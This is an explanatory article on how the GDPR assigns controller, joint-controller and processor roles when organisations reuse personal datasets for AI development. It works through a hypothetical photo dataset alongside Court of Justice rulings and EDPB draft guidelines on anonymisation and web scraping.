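# GDPR controller roles and the duties of organisations that reuse personal datasets for AI development

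## What the GDPR covers when a dataset changes hands

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) is the European Union's general law on the use of information about people. It replaced a 1995 directive and has applied since 25 May 2018 to companies, public bodies, universities and associations. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the person or body that decides why and how to use the data. According to Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, one of the GDPR's main practical effects is that protections have to follow the data from one organisation to the next.

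AI developers often run into that effect because few of them collect all their training data themselves. They download public collections, buy files from brokers, or use datasets that research groups released years earlier. The organisation that built, published or sold such a dataset is the source controller, and the organisation that takes it for its own AI development is the reuser. Downloading the dataset usually gives the reuser a new set of duties, beyond any legal work the source controller has done.

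In a hypothetical case, a university collects 2 million captioned photos from a photo-sharing site and publishes them as a dataset. A French company downloads the whole dataset, including 300,000 photos that show identifiable faces. The company hires a labelling firm to tag the images, uses them to further train an existing model (fine-tuning), and later republishes a cleaned version of the dataset.

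### The legal terms, applied to the photos

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Article 4 of the GDPR mentions names, identification numbers, location data and online identifiers, as well as features of someone's physical, genetic, economic or cultural identity. In its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the EU's national regulators sit, lists pictures alongside names and contact details as data that identifies a person directly. So the lack of names in the French company's image files does not mean that it holds no personal data.

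The data subject is the person the data is about. Besides the people shown in the photos, data subjects include anyone named in a caption and, if the dataset includes their account names, the photographers. Companies and other legal persons are not data subjects. The GDPR does not apply to dead people's data, but member states may make their own rules for it.

Processing covers nearly anything an organisation can do with personal data, whether by automated means or not. Article 4 lists collection, storage, alteration, consultation, use, dissemination and erasure among its examples. The university processed the photos when it collected and published them. The company processes them when it downloads them, stores them, resizes them, trains on them and uploads the cleaned version. Even if the company had never used the photos after downloading them, storing and later deleting them would still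 have been processing.

The university is the controller for collecting and publishing the data, and the company is a controller for what it does with them afterwards, since each determines the purposes and means of its own work. The labelling firm is a processor because it tags images on the company's behalf. A recipient is anyone to whom personal data are disclosed, whether or not they are a third party. The company is a recipient of the university's data, and the labelling firm is a recipient of the company's. Everyone who downloads the cleaned version is also a recipient. A recipient can be a controller or a processor, so the term does not establish who is responsible for what happens to the data next.

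### When the GDPR applies to a reuser

Under Article 2, the GDPR does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activity, police and prosecution work by the competent authorities (which has its own directive), or activities beyond the reach of EU law, such as national security. Somebody who sorts family pictures with a home-made classifier is therefore exempt, but a company that fine-tunes a commercial model is not.

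Under Article 3(1), the GDPR applies to processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the Union, wherever the processing takes place. An establishment means real activity through stable arrangements, so it can be a branch or a subsidiary. The French company is therefore covered, even if it rents its computers in Oregon.

The GDPR also applies to the company's use of all the photos. It protects people whatever their nationality or place of residence. France's supervisory authority, the CNIL, says in its how-to sheets on AI development that a reuser established in the EU must comply even if somebody built the dataset outside the EU from the personal data of people outside the EU. If the university were in Brazil and everyone in the photos were a Brazilian who had never left the country, the company would owe them the same duties it owes a Parisian. The CNIL says the same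 of models trained abroad, where those models contain personal data.

The GDPR applies to a reuser with no establishment in the EU mainly when its processing relates to offering goods or services, paid or free, to data subjects in the Union, or to monitoring their behaviour there. The fact that people in the Union can open a website does not prove that it offers them goods or services. Better evidence is a European language or currency combined with the possibility of ordering, or a mention of customers in the Union. According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), deciding whether processing counts as monitoring involves checking whether people are tracked on the internet, including whether they may later be profiled.

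These tests are hard to apply to AI training. Article 3(2) covers offers of goods or services to "such data subjects", meaning the people whose data the organisation processes, but the people in a training set are often not the customers. On that wording, an American developer who trains on photos of Europeans and sells only to American hospitals does not clearly fall under either test. A developer who uses the same photos to build a tool for tracking what people in Europe do online is much easier to place under the monitoring test.

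### Identifiability depends on who holds the data: *EDPS v SRB*

A clear photograph of a face can identify its subject to many people. It is less obvious whether other training data identifies anyone, such as patient records without names or user comments with a random code in place of the account name. Replacing identifiers with codes, while keeping the key separately and under protection, is called pseudonymisation. A reuser mainly needs to know whether coded data is still personal in the hands of somebody who does not have the key. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, answered this question on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*, Case C-413/23 P.

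The case arose from the failure of Spain's Banco Popular, which the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, put into resolution in June 2017. The SRB then had to decide whether to compensate the former shareholders and creditors, and it invited them to comment on its preliminary decision. *Between Nuance and Caution* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) describes the procedure. People first registered with proof of identity and of what they had owned. They then submitted comments through a form, and each comment received a random 33-character code. The SRB staff who read the comments could not see the registration data. They filtered and grouped the comments, removed duplicates, and passed some of them to the accounting firm Deloitte, which was valuing the effects of the resolution. Deloitte received the codes without the key, and could not tell whether one person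 or several had made a given comment.

Several shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for the EU's own institutions, agreed that the SRB had breached its duty to inform them. The SRB challenged that decision in the General Court, the EU's lower court, which annulled it in April 2023. The EDPS appealed.

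In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled three points, the first of which was whether the comments "related to" their authors. The General Court had wanted the EDPS to examine the comments' content, purpose and effects. The Court of Justice held that this was unnecessary for personal opinions, because an opinion expresses a person's thinking and is by nature closely linked to that person. This is relevant to anyone who trains AI on reviews or forum posts.

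On the second point, the court agreed in principle with the SRB's side that pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for every person. If the coding prevents someone other than the controller from identifying the people behind the data, the data is not personal for them. Stalla-Bourdillon draws two conditions from the judgment. The recipient must be unable to undo the protective measures, and the measures must actually prevent identification by other routes, such as cross-checking against other information. If nobody can rule out that a recipient has reasonable means to identify people, the data counts as personal both for the transfer and for everything the recipient does with it. In her reading, whoever claims that the data is anonymous must prove it.

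The third point decided the appeal against the SRB. The SRB had argued that it did not have to tell anyone about Deloitte if the comments were anonymous from Deloitte's position. The Court assessed the duty to inform from the SRB's position at the time of collection. It reasoned that the duty is part of the legal relationship between the data subject and the controller, and so concerns the information as the controller received it, before any transfer to a third party. Under the SRB's argument, its duty to the shareholders would have depended on what another firm could later do with a file that did not yet exist. Stalla-Bourdillon adds that the Court stressed the value of good information for valid consent and for people to exercise their rights.

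The same file can therefore fall outside the GDPR for the organisation that receives it while the sender still has to notify people of the transfer. It is less certain how far this applies to scraped data. The shareholders gave their comments directly to the SRB, whereas the university took its photos from a website, which the GDPR covers with a separate notice provision, Article 14. The case also arose under Regulation 2018/1725, the parallel law for EU institutions, but this matters less because the Court described the two laws' definitions of personal data as essentially identical.

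The judgment is of little help to the French company. The SRB could withhold from Deloitte the table that matched codes to names, but the French company can see the faces in the university's photographs. A reuser that receives only purchase histories under random codes has a better argument that the data is not personal in its hands, though it must be able to prove this.

### What the draft anonymisation guidelines add

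The Court gave no method for testing whether identification is realistic. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted as a draft on 7 July 2026, propose one and update guidance from 2014. Under the draft, if the French company blurred the 300,000 faces and wanted to call the dataset anonymous, it would first ask for whom the data is supposed to be anonymous.

If the company keeps the photos to itself, whether the people in them are identifiable depends mainly on the company's own position. If it publishes them, it has to consider everyone who might download them. The Board cites *OC v Commission*, an earlier case in which the Court assessed a press release from the position of investigative journalists, who research better than the average reader. Depending on the circumstances, the people to consider may also include rogue employees, the individual's acquaintances, intelligence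 agencies and criminals. Stalla-Bourdillon had criticised the judgment for considering only the expected recipient, and the draft largely corrects this.

If an organisation is reasonably likely to pass data to somebody who may have the means to identify people, the EDPB treats the data as personal for the sender as well, even if the sender could not identify anyone on its own. A company that puts photos on a public server therefore cannot argue that they are not personal data just because it does not know who is in them.

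The company must then ask which means of identification are reasonably likely. Under the Court's case law a means drops out where the risk is insignificant in reality, because identification would be impossible, would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or would break the law. The Board narrows several excuses that dataset users might reach for:

- A contractual ban on identifying people, such as a dataset licence may contain, is not a prohibition by law. It can support technical measures, but the parties can revise it or ignore it.
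- Lack of interest in who the people are is a weak argument, because motives change and identification can happen by accident.
- Lack of skill does not help an organisation that could easily hire somebody with the skill.
- Even a genuine legal prohibition stops counting if there is sufficient evidence of a concrete risk that people will break it.

The Board proposes three technical criteria. "No Record Isolation" is met when no combination of values in the data is unique to one individual. "No Linkage" concerns matching a record with information held elsewhere, and is likely to be met when nobody has recorded the same information elsewhere and it does not correlate with similar information about the same person. "No Inference" is met when nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data.

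That last criterion needs care, because almost any statistic supports some guess about somebody. In the Board's example, someone told that green is a popular colour might guess that Connor likes green. The guess comes from knowledge of the population, so it does not make the statement Connor's personal data. To distinguish such guesses from inferences that depend on a person's own records, the Board suggests running the same anonymisation process A on the original dataset D and on a copy D′ without John Smith's records. If a prediction about John Smith works equally well from A(D) and A(D′), it cannot depend on his data. If it works only from A(D), the output still relates to him.

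Data that meets all three criteria is safely anonymous. Data that fails any of them needs further analysis, particularly of whether anybody could single out individuals. The blurred photos would probably do badly on the first two. Few photographs are alike, so most records are unique, and the unblurred originals may still be on the photo-sharing site, where an image search could match them. Blurring may be well worth doing as a safeguard, but publishing the result as "anonymous" would be rash. The Board warns controllers against using that word, or "de-identified", where people remain identifiable.

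An organisation can run the test in two ways. In the contextual approach, it assesses what each relevant party could realistically do. In the simplified approach, it ignores the differences between parties and asks, in effect, whether anyone with every resource could identify people. The simplified approach errs on the side of treating anonymous data as personal, but it is not a stricter legal standard, and outsiders cannot use it to prove that a controller is breaking the law.

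Under the draft, when an organisation processes data on behalf of another, whether the data are personal is judged from the other organisation's position. If the photos are personal data for the company, they are also personal data for the labelling firm, regardless of what the firm could find out by itself. The Board gives the example of an analytics agency working for a retailer. Most reusers are more like the Board's contrasting example, an independent research institute that receives patient records without names and decides for itself what to do with them. The institute may judge from its own position whether the records are personal data.

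Anonymising data is itself processing, so the company needs a legal basis for blurring the faces. Anonymous data can also become personal again as techniques improve and more information becomes available, and whoever is processing it at that point is responsible for it. The Board recommends periodically reassessing whether the data is still anonymous.

### Datasets that mix personal and other data

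Most large datasets mix personal and non-personal data. The company's collection has 300,000 photos with identifiable faces and 1.7 million others, many of them presumably of landscapes, food or pets. In its web-scraping draft, the EDPB states that the GDPR applies to the processing of the personal data in a mixed dataset. It is stricter in its anonymisation draft, where it states that an organisation that does not treat the parts separately should treat the entire dataset as containing personal data. A dataset is anonymous as a whole only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every person in it.

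The two statements are compatible. A picture of a mountain does not become personal data because it shares a folder with a portrait. But a company that stores, copies and trains on the folder as one unit processes the portraits every time, so it cannot claim that 85 per cent of the operation falls outside the law. The Board compares this to the Court's approach in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, where a dataset that included some sensitive data counted as entirely sensitive if nobody could process its parts separately.

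If the company wants to keep the other 1.7 million photos outside the GDPR, it has to split them off, handle them separately and check them for personal data. A photo without a face may still have a caption with a full name, or show a number plate or a house with its address. The figure of 300,000 counts only identifiable faces, so the number of photos with personal data is probably higher.

### How much weight each source carries

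The GDPR's articles bind everyone within its scope, and the Court of Justice's judgments on what those articles mean bind national courts and regulators. The recitals have less force. Hoofnagle and colleagues call them even more indeterminate than the articles, though the Court sometimes refers to them.

Final EDPB guidelines are persuasive. The regulators who investigate complaints adopted them together, so a reuser who departs from them should expect to have to explain why. The Court of Justice is free to disagree with the Board, and it did in *EDPS v SRB*. The official notice of the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), lists the Board as intervening for the EDPS and the European Commission for the SRB. The EDPS won the appeal, but the Court rejected the EDPS's view, supported by the Board, that pseudonymised data is always personal. The notice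 also records that the case went back to the General Court, which must follow the Court of Justice on the law. Guidance from a single national authority, such as the CNIL's how-to sheets, mainly shows how that authority reads the rules.

Drafts carry even less weight. The guidelines on anonymisation and web scraping are both version 1.0, and the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the end of consultation on both. On 17 November the EDPB still offered only version 1.0 of the web-scraping guidelines. Changes are quite possible. The American privacy group EPIC urged the EDPB to go further on scraping, and the law firm SKW Schwarz expected many submissions on anonymisation, partly because EU legislators were discussing GDPR amendments that affect the concept of personal data.

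Some passages in the Board's draft are more open to change than others. The statement that data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another restates a judgment, so the Board could not withdraw it. The Board itself added the rule that a processor takes over its controller's position. In the SRB case, the EDPS had argued that Deloitte was a processor and that its position should therefore not be separated from the SRB's, but the Court declined to examine the argument because it could decide the appeal without it.

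## How the law decides who is a controller

In the SRB case, the Court of Justice (CJEU) did not have to decide whether Deloitte was a processor. A reuser does have to determine its own role, because its duties depend on it. Article 4(7) of the GDPR defines a controller as the body that, "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means of the processing". The EDPB explains this definition in the final version of its Guidelines 07/2020. The Court has applied the definition to a Facebook page, door-to-door preaching, a "Like" button, a pandemic app, an official gazette, an advertising standard and a website for small ads. The cases about the Facebook page, the preaching and the button arose under the 1995 directive, but they remain relevant because the GDPR kept its definition.

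### The wording of Article 4(7)

A controller can be a company, a public authority, an association or a single person. When an employee or a department makes the decisions, the controller is normally the whole organisation. If the French company's head of research chose the university's photos and decided what to train on them, the company is responsible for that choice. An employee who secretly copied the photos to start her own business would be acting outside her authority and for her own purposes. The company would still have needed to take suitable precautions, such as training its staff.

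"Determines" refers to decision-making power. The EDPB suggests asking why the processing takes place and who decided that it should. Where EU or national law fixes the purposes and means, it may also name the controller, or imply one by giving a body a task that requires personal data, such as paying welfare benefits. Most reusers have no such law to rely on, so they must look at the facts. An organisation can be a controller without wanting personal data. In the EDPB's view, it is a controller even if it wrongly believed that its files contained none, so the French company would not be exempt because it was interested only in the landscapes.

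The "purposes" are the reasons for the processing, and the "means" are how it is done. A controller must decide both, though it can leave some of the means to somebody else. A processor can never decide the purpose. The CNIL gives the example of a video streaming platform that trains a recommendation system on customer data it collected to provide its service. The platform is the controller of the training because it chose both the new purpose and the data.

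The words "of the processing" tie the role to particular operations, so the same organisation can be a controller for one operation, a processor for another, and have no role in a third. The Board cautions against dividing the work too finely, because operations that look separate when viewed individually may together form a set with a joint purpose and jointly chosen means. The organisations involved may then be joint controllers of the whole set.

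The phrase "alone or jointly with others" means that several organisations can be controllers of the same processing, and that an organisation can be a controller without making every decision about that processing.

### Essential and non-essential means

A processor inevitably decides some details of how it processes data, so not every choice of means can make an organisation a controller. The EDPB therefore distinguishes essential means, which only the controller may decide, from non-essential means, which the controller may leave to the processor. Essential means are closely linked to the purpose and scope of the processing, and to whether it is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Non-essential means are practical matters of implementation.

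The CNIL uses almost the same definition on its English page about roles in AI development, but its list of examples is different:

| Decision | In the photo example | EDPB | CNIL, English page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Photos with or without captions | Essential | Essential |
| Whose data | Everyone in the photos, or adults only | Essential | Essential |
| Duration | Deletion after fine-tuning, or storage for the next model | Essential | Essential |
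| Recipients | The labelling firm only, or anyone who downloads the cleaned version | Essential | Essential |
| Hardware and software | The program used for tagging | Non-essential | Essential |
| Security | The detailed protective measures | Non-essential | Essential |

As worded, the CNIL's page departs from the Board's guidelines. Taken literally, it would mean that a labelling firm that tagged the photos with its own software on its own servers had decided on essential means, as would almost any specialist contractor. The CNIL's own examples do not support this awkward result. In them, the developer is a controller because it chose the purpose and selected the data, regardless of who picked the hardware. The CNIL is also a member of the Board that adopted the guidelines. A reuser can reasonably follow the Board's division.

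A controller should know which tools its contractors use. The European Data Protection Board expects it to be fully informed about the means of processing, and recommends that the contract record at least the necessary technical and organisational measures. A French company that approves its labelling firm's software and security in writing satisfies the Board and also addresses most of the risk created by the CNIL's wording.

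Two examples in the guidelines show how deciding the essential means can make a company a controller. In both, a company wants to know which consumers might like its products and hires a research agency, which gives it only statistics. In the first, the company tells the agency what information it wants and supplies the questions for participants. The company is the controller, even though it never sees an individual answer, and the agency is its processor. In the second, the agency produces the statistics from questionnaires that it had already collected and analysed by its own methods. The agency is the sole controller, and the company has no role under data protection law. The outcomes differ, even if the statistics are identical, because only the first company decided which personal data the agency would collect.

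### Actual influence and the contract

According to Financier Worldwide's *Controllership existentialism*, whether a business is a controller or a processor is a matter of fact. If the contract decided it instead, two companies could name the one with no money as controller, and the people in the dataset would have to accept an agreement they had never seen. In a non-binding opinion given before the Court ruled in the Jehovah's Witnesses case, Advocate General Paolo Mengozzi warned that excessive formalism would make the rules easy to circumvent.

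A contract is still useful evidence. According to the EDPB, its description of the roles can be followed if there is no reason to doubt that it reflects reality. Even a contract that does not mention data protection may show who takes the decisions. But if the facts contradict the contract, the facts determine the roles. In one of the EDPB's examples, a marketing firm whose contract calls it a processor also uses its client's customer database to develop its own business. Under Article 28(10), the firm becomes a controller for that extra use, which also infringes the GDPR.

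Bargaining power is also a poor guide to who is a controller. A customer that chooses a standard cloud storage service for its own purposes is the controller, even if the provider is a large company whose terms the customer can only accept or refuse. The provider is a processor as long as it stores the data only for its customers and on their instructions.

### Common and converging decisions

Joint control is easiest to recognise when organisations agree together why and how to process the data. The EDPB calls this a common decision. It also recognises converging decisions, which organisations take separately but which complement each other.

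The Board illustrates converging decisions with a recruitment service. A headhunter matches candidates to jobs using its own database of CVs, and an employer that wants to hire staff adds the CVs it has received directly. The two never formally decide anything together, but the search for suitable candidates depends on both the headhunter's decision to run the service and the employer's decision to supply its CVs. They are therefore joint controllers of the search. The headhunter remains the sole controller for managing its database, and the employer for interviewing and hiring.

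According to the guidelines, an important sign of converging decisions is that the processing would be impossible without both parties, because their contributions are inextricably linked. The CJEU put the test less strictly in *Case C‑683/21* (2023), usually called NVSC after the Lithuanian health centre involved. It required the decisions to complement each other so that each has a tangible impact on the purposes and means, but did not add that the processing must be impossible without both parties. A company that shaped another organisation's data collection would therefore be unwise to rely only on the argument that the collection would have gone ahead anyway.

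Organisations can cooperate, and even profit from the same data, without being joint controllers. The Board treats mutual benefit as, at most, an indication of joint control. A contractor whose only interest is its fee is a processor. Organisations can be separate controllers if they use the same database for purposes that each sets independently, or if they handle the same data one after another. The CNIL regards the publisher and the reuser of a dataset as separate controllers in principle.

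### Control without access or written instructions

Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a German education company, promoted its courses on a Facebook fan page. According to the CJEU's *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), Facebook stored cookies with a unique code on visitors' devices, where they stayed active for two years, and gave the company free anonymous statistics about the page's visitors. The company could not negotiate the terms. In November 2011 the regulator in Schleswig-Holstein ordered the company to deactivate the page because neither the company nor Facebook had told visitors about the data collection. The company objected that it had no influence over what Facebook did and that the regulator should have acted against Facebook instead.

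In June 2018 the Court held that the company was a controller jointly with Facebook (C-210/16). The company had set parameters that depended on its target audience and its own promotional aims. It could ask for figures on visitors' age, sex, relationships, occupations and purchases, and by asking it caused Facebook to process the data behind them. It did not matter that the company had no access to the personal data (Mansoori, 2018, *Facebook fan page case*). However, the Court accepted that merely using a social network does not make someone a controller.

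A developer who sets the criteria for another firm's data processing can therefore become a controller without accessing the data. Suppose the French company told a data firm to fine-tune a model on photos of people over 60, and received only the finished model. Never having seen the photos would not be a defence.

*Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (C-25/17) concerned members of the Jehovah's Witnesses community in Finland who preached from door to door. They took notes as a memory aid, recording names, addresses and what people had said about their beliefs. The community controlled this loosely. It divided areas among the preachers and kept a list of people who did not want any more visits. Members could decide for themselves whether to collect data, and the community had no access to their notes apart from that list.

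In July 2018, the CJEU ruled that the Jehovah's Witnesses community was a controller jointly with its members who preached, because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching and knew in general terms that they collected data to spread its faith (press release, *A religious community, such as the Jehovah's Witnesses, is a controller*, 2018). The Court did not require proof that the community had given written instructions. An AI laboratory that recruits volunteers to film street scenes and assigns each of them a district would be in a similar position, even if it lets them choose what to film and never writes a protocol.

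### Commissioning a tool that collects data

On 24 March 2020, Lithuania's health minister told the director of the National Public Health Centre (NVSC) to organise the immediate purchase of a system for monitoring people exposed to COVID-19. Three days later, someone claiming to represent the centre told a company called ITSS that the centre had chosen it to build an app. The centre's employees then emailed ITSS about the questions the app should ask. The app appeared in Google's store on 4 April, and 3,802 people had used it by 26 May, providing data such as their names, addresses, telephone numbers, personal identification numbers and coordinates.

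The centre abandoned its purchase of the app for lack of money. It signed no contract with ITSS and did not authorise the app's release. When the Lithuanian regulator fined both organisations, the centre argued that ITSS was the only controller, and ITSS argued that it was only a processor.

In December 2023 the CJEU held that Lithuania's National Public Health Centre could be a controller of the data processed through a COVID-19 app (C-683/21). The centre had commissioned the app to help it manage the pandemic, had planned for it to process users' data, and had taken an active part in deciding what users would be asked. It could be a controller even though there was no contract and it had neither bought the app nor processed any data itself. The app's privacy policy named the centre as a controller, but the Court considered this relevant only if the centre had expressly or implicitly agreed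 to be named.

The Court also held that organisations can be joint controllers without a formal arrangement between them. Article 26 requires joint controllers to divide their duties in an arrangement, but this duty applies only to organisations that are already joint controllers. Organisations therefore cannot avoid joint control by failing to make an arrangement.

The centre would not be a controller of the processing that followed the app's release if it had expressly objected to the release beforehand. On 15 May it asked ITSS to remove all references to itself from the app, but by then the app had been running for nearly six weeks.

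For datasets, the judgment means an organisation can become a controller before it pays for anything or receives any records. A developer that orders a dataset or a collection tool and helps write the specification has already begun to take part in the decisions. If the developer changes its mind, it should object clearly, preferably in writing, before collection begins.

In answer to another question from the Lithuanian court, the CJEU held that testing an IT system with copies of personal data counts as processing, unless the data are anonymous or fictitious. The reason for an operation does not affect whether it is processing. If the French company runs a sample of the university's portraits through its training software to test the software, it is already processing personal data for its own purposes.

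### Where control stops

Fashion ID, a German online clothing retailer, placed Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button caused visitors' browsers to send personal data to Facebook, whether or not they clicked it or had a Facebook account. A consumer association sued, and in July 2019 the EU Court of Justice held that Fashion ID was a joint controller with Facebook for collecting and transmitting the data (C-40/17). The retailer had embedded the button to make its goods more visible on Facebook, and by doing so it had decisively influenced the transfer.

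But the Court did not hold Fashion ID responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because the retailer determined neither the purposes nor the means of that processing. An organisation is a joint controller only of the operations whose purposes and means it helps to determine, not of earlier or later ones that somebody else decides on alone. The university and the French company are therefore each responsible only for their own processing of the photos, as long as neither helped decide why or how the other processed them.

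In *IAB Europe* (C-604/22), the Court applied this limit to an organisation that writes rules for others. IAB Europe, an online advertising industry association, had created a framework for recording users' privacy preferences. When a user accepts or refuses advertising cookies on a participating website, software encodes the choice in a string of characters and shares the string with data brokers and advertising platforms. The framework contained binding technical specifications for producing, storing and sharing the string, and IAB Europe could exclude members who broke its rules.

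The Court ruled in March 2024 that IAB Europe could be a joint controller with its members for processing users' preferences under the framework, even without direct access to the data. It held that IAB Europe was not a joint controller for what websites and other third parties later did on the basis of those preferences, such as targeting advertisements, unless it was shown to have also influenced the purposes and means of that later processing. In May 2025, the Brussels court that had referred the case likewise treated IAB Europe as a joint controller for the preference strings but not for the advertising auctions that followed.

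A consortium that sets and enforces a binding format for collecting consent or labelling faces could share control over the operations that the format governs. Ordinary licence terms are a weaker form of influence. The CNIL accepts that a dataset's publisher may set conditions to limit reuse without, in principle, becoming responsible for that reuse. Otherwise, publishers who tried to prevent misuse would take on more responsibility than those who did not.

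### Publishing and hosting other people's material

*État belge* (C-231/22) began with a notary's mistake. A Belgian company had reduced its capital, and the notary prepared an extract of the decision for publication in the *Moniteur belge*, the official gazette. He included a passage that the law did not require, which gave the names of two shareholders, the sums repaid to them and their bank account numbers. A court registry forwarded the extract to the gazette, which published it unchanged, as the law required. One of the shareholders asked for the passage to be deleted, but the ministry responsible for the gazette refused.

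In January 2024, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the body in charge of an official gazette could be a controller even though it had not chosen the text or decided whether to publish it. This was because national law had determined the purposes and means of the publication and had, at least indirectly, given that body the task of publishing. The body was also solely responsible for making its own processing comply with the GDPR's basic principles, unless national law made it jointly responsible with others involved in the publication, such as the notary.

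Like the Belgian gazette, an organisation that mirrors a dataset without changing it can still be a controller of its own copying and publication, and it cannot simply send complaints back to whoever made the mistake. However, Belgian law had assigned the gazette its task. A private mirror usually has no such law and becomes a controller because it decided to publish the files.

The Court's Grand Chamber went further in *Russmedia* (C-492/23) on 2 December 2025. According to a summary of the case by Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, an unidentified person placed an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace on 1 August 2018. It falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her telephone number and photographs of her, used without her consent. Russmedia Digital removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it.

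The CJEU (2025) held that Russmedia, the operator of an online marketplace, was a controller of the personal data in an advertisement that a user had written. Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms of use gave it the right to copy, distribute and modify them and to pass them on to partners. It also influenced the means of processing by deciding how the site presented and organised the advertisements. Korpisaari (2026) notes in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* that the operator could be a joint controller with the user who had posted the unlawful content, and that it could not use the e-Commerce Directive's exemptions for hosting services to limit its GDPR duties.

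Commentators disagree about how far the judgment reaches. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* describes it as a consistent combination of established principles, with no fundamentally new ones. A commentary on LexBlog warns against drawing general conclusions from a case about sensitive data and a severe breach of privacy. That warning is more persuasive for the operator's duties to check advertisements before publication, which the Court connected with sensitive data, than for the question of who is a controller. Article 4(7) sets the same test for a bank account number as for a false claim about somebody's sex life.

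An organisation that hosts datasets for its users should therefore check its own terms of use. If it reserves the right to use uploaded files for its own commercial purposes and decides how to present them, it may be a joint controller for their publication. A service that only stores files on its customers' instructions is much more likely to be a processor.

### Has the concept become too wide?

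Lawyers objected to this line of cases almost as soon as it began. In *Joint data controllers* (July 2018), the law firm Kingsley Napley called the Court's approach "maximalist" and probably counter-intuitive to many people, because an organisation could be a joint controller of data it had no right to see. In *Door-to-door Preaching and Classification as a Data Controller* (2018), the Society for Computers and Law wrote that the Court arguably supported the "Oprah effect", in which everybody who touches data becomes a controller, though it found the Court's comments somewhat more nuanced than that.

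Michal Bobek, the advocate general in *Fashion ID*, made the fullest objection to treating everyone who makes processing possible as a joint controller. He asked why that test would not also cover the internet provider and the electricity company. He feared that if everyone were responsible, no one would be held responsible in practice, because the party with real control could shift the blame to the others. Naming a controller is meant to tell people and regulators where to turn, and naming ten may make that less clear than naming one.

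The Court has held that joint responsibility need not mean equal responsibility. Organisations may take part at different stages and to different degrees, so the responsibility of each must be assessed in the light of all the circumstances. European Law Blog (2024) points to this qualification in its account of *NVSC*, where the centre apparently had no access to the data. The Lithuanian regulator had distinguished between the two parties, fining the centre €12,000 and ITSS €3,000.

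This answers only part of the objection. A regulator can grade its penalties, and joint controllers can divide the work according to who is able to do it. But a test that depends on all the circumstances gives little help to an organisation that wants to know in advance how much it must do. The grading also does not bind the people in the data, who may exercise their rights against each joint controller under Article 26(3), whatever the controllers have arranged between themselves. Someone in a jointly controlled dataset can therefore send an access request to the controller with the smallest role, and that controller must make sure the request is dealt with.

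The conditions for being a controller are a better answer to Bobek than the grading of responsibility. The electricity company has no purpose of its own for the visitors' data and no influence over which data anyone collects, so it is not a controller. *Fashion ID* and *IAB Europe* limit each party's responsibility to the operations it helped to shape, and *NVSC* lets an organisation dissociate itself before a release. However, *Russmedia* makes the purpose requirement less clear. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a mere commercial benefit does not count as a purpose of processing, but Russmedia's commercial interest in publishing advertisements did count, together with the broad rights it had reserved. The Court has not said how much a host must reserve before its business interest becomes a purpose of its own.

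The objection is of little use to the French company, because even a narrow definition would make it a controller. It chose the photos, decided what to train on them and will decide who receives the cleaned version. How broadly the law defines a controller matters more to other organisations involved with the dataset, such as a website that hosts it or a consortium that sets its format.

### Questions for settling a role

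An organisation can work through these questions in order. It should record its answers, because a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR.

1. **Which operation is at issue?** List the collection, publication, download, labelling, training and republication separately, then check whether some of them really form a single project with a shared purpose.
2. **Does a law name the controller or assign the task?** If it does, that normally settles the role for the operation in question.
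3. **Who decided that the operation should take place, and for what purpose?** Look at what people did, including emails and informal requests. An organisation can have decided this without ever holding the data.
4. **Who chose the essential means?** These are the type of data, the people concerned, the storage period and the recipients. The choice of software or detailed security measures is weak evidence of control.
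5. **Does the other party have a purpose of its own, beyond its fee?** If it has none and follows instructions, it is a processor. If it uses the data for itself, it is a controller for that use.
6. **Did more than one party shape both the purposes and the means of the same operation?** If they did so through a common decision or through decisions that complement each other, they are joint controllers. If each decided independently about its own operations, they are separate controllers.
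7. **Where does each party's influence begin and end?** Joint control of the collection does not by itself extend to later training, and a party that wants no part in a planned release should object before it happens.
8. **Do the contract and the privacy notice match these answers?** If they do not, correct the documents or change the practice. Joint controllers also need an arrangement under Article 26 that divides their duties, and must make its essence available to the people in the data.

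## Working out the roles in common dataset arrangements

Most projects that reuse data follow one of a few patterns. In each, the roles depend mainly on who chose the data and whose purpose the work serves. The table assumes that the dataset contains personal data. An Article 28 contract binds a processor to its controller, and an Article 26 arrangement divides the duties of joint controllers.

| Arrangement | Deciding facts | Likely roles | Paperwork |
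|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains on its own customers' data | It picks the new purpose and the data | Controller | No contract; a written record of the new purpose and whether it is compatible with the old one |
| A scraper builds a dataset to order | The developer specifies sources and categories of data in documented instructions | Developer: controller. Scraper: processor | Article 28 contract with the specification attached |
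| A developer takes a ready-made dataset | The publisher or seller built it for its own reasons | Separate controllers | Neither document; a supply agreement is advisable if the data is bought |
| Two organisations plan a model and agree the collection criteria | They decide the purpose and essential means together | Joint controllers | Article 26 arrangement |
| A labelling firm or cloud host works for a developer | It follows instructions and has no use of its own for the data | Developer: controller. Firm or host: processor | Article 28 contract |
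| A developer fine-tunes another's model on its own data and machines | It picks the purpose and the data | Controller; the model's original developer has no role in the fine-tuning | No contract for the fine-tuning; a written record of purpose and data |
| The model's owner does the fine-tuning for a customer | The customer gives real instructions, or the two decide together | Customer: controller, owner: processor; or joint controllers | Article 28 contract or Article 26 arrangement |
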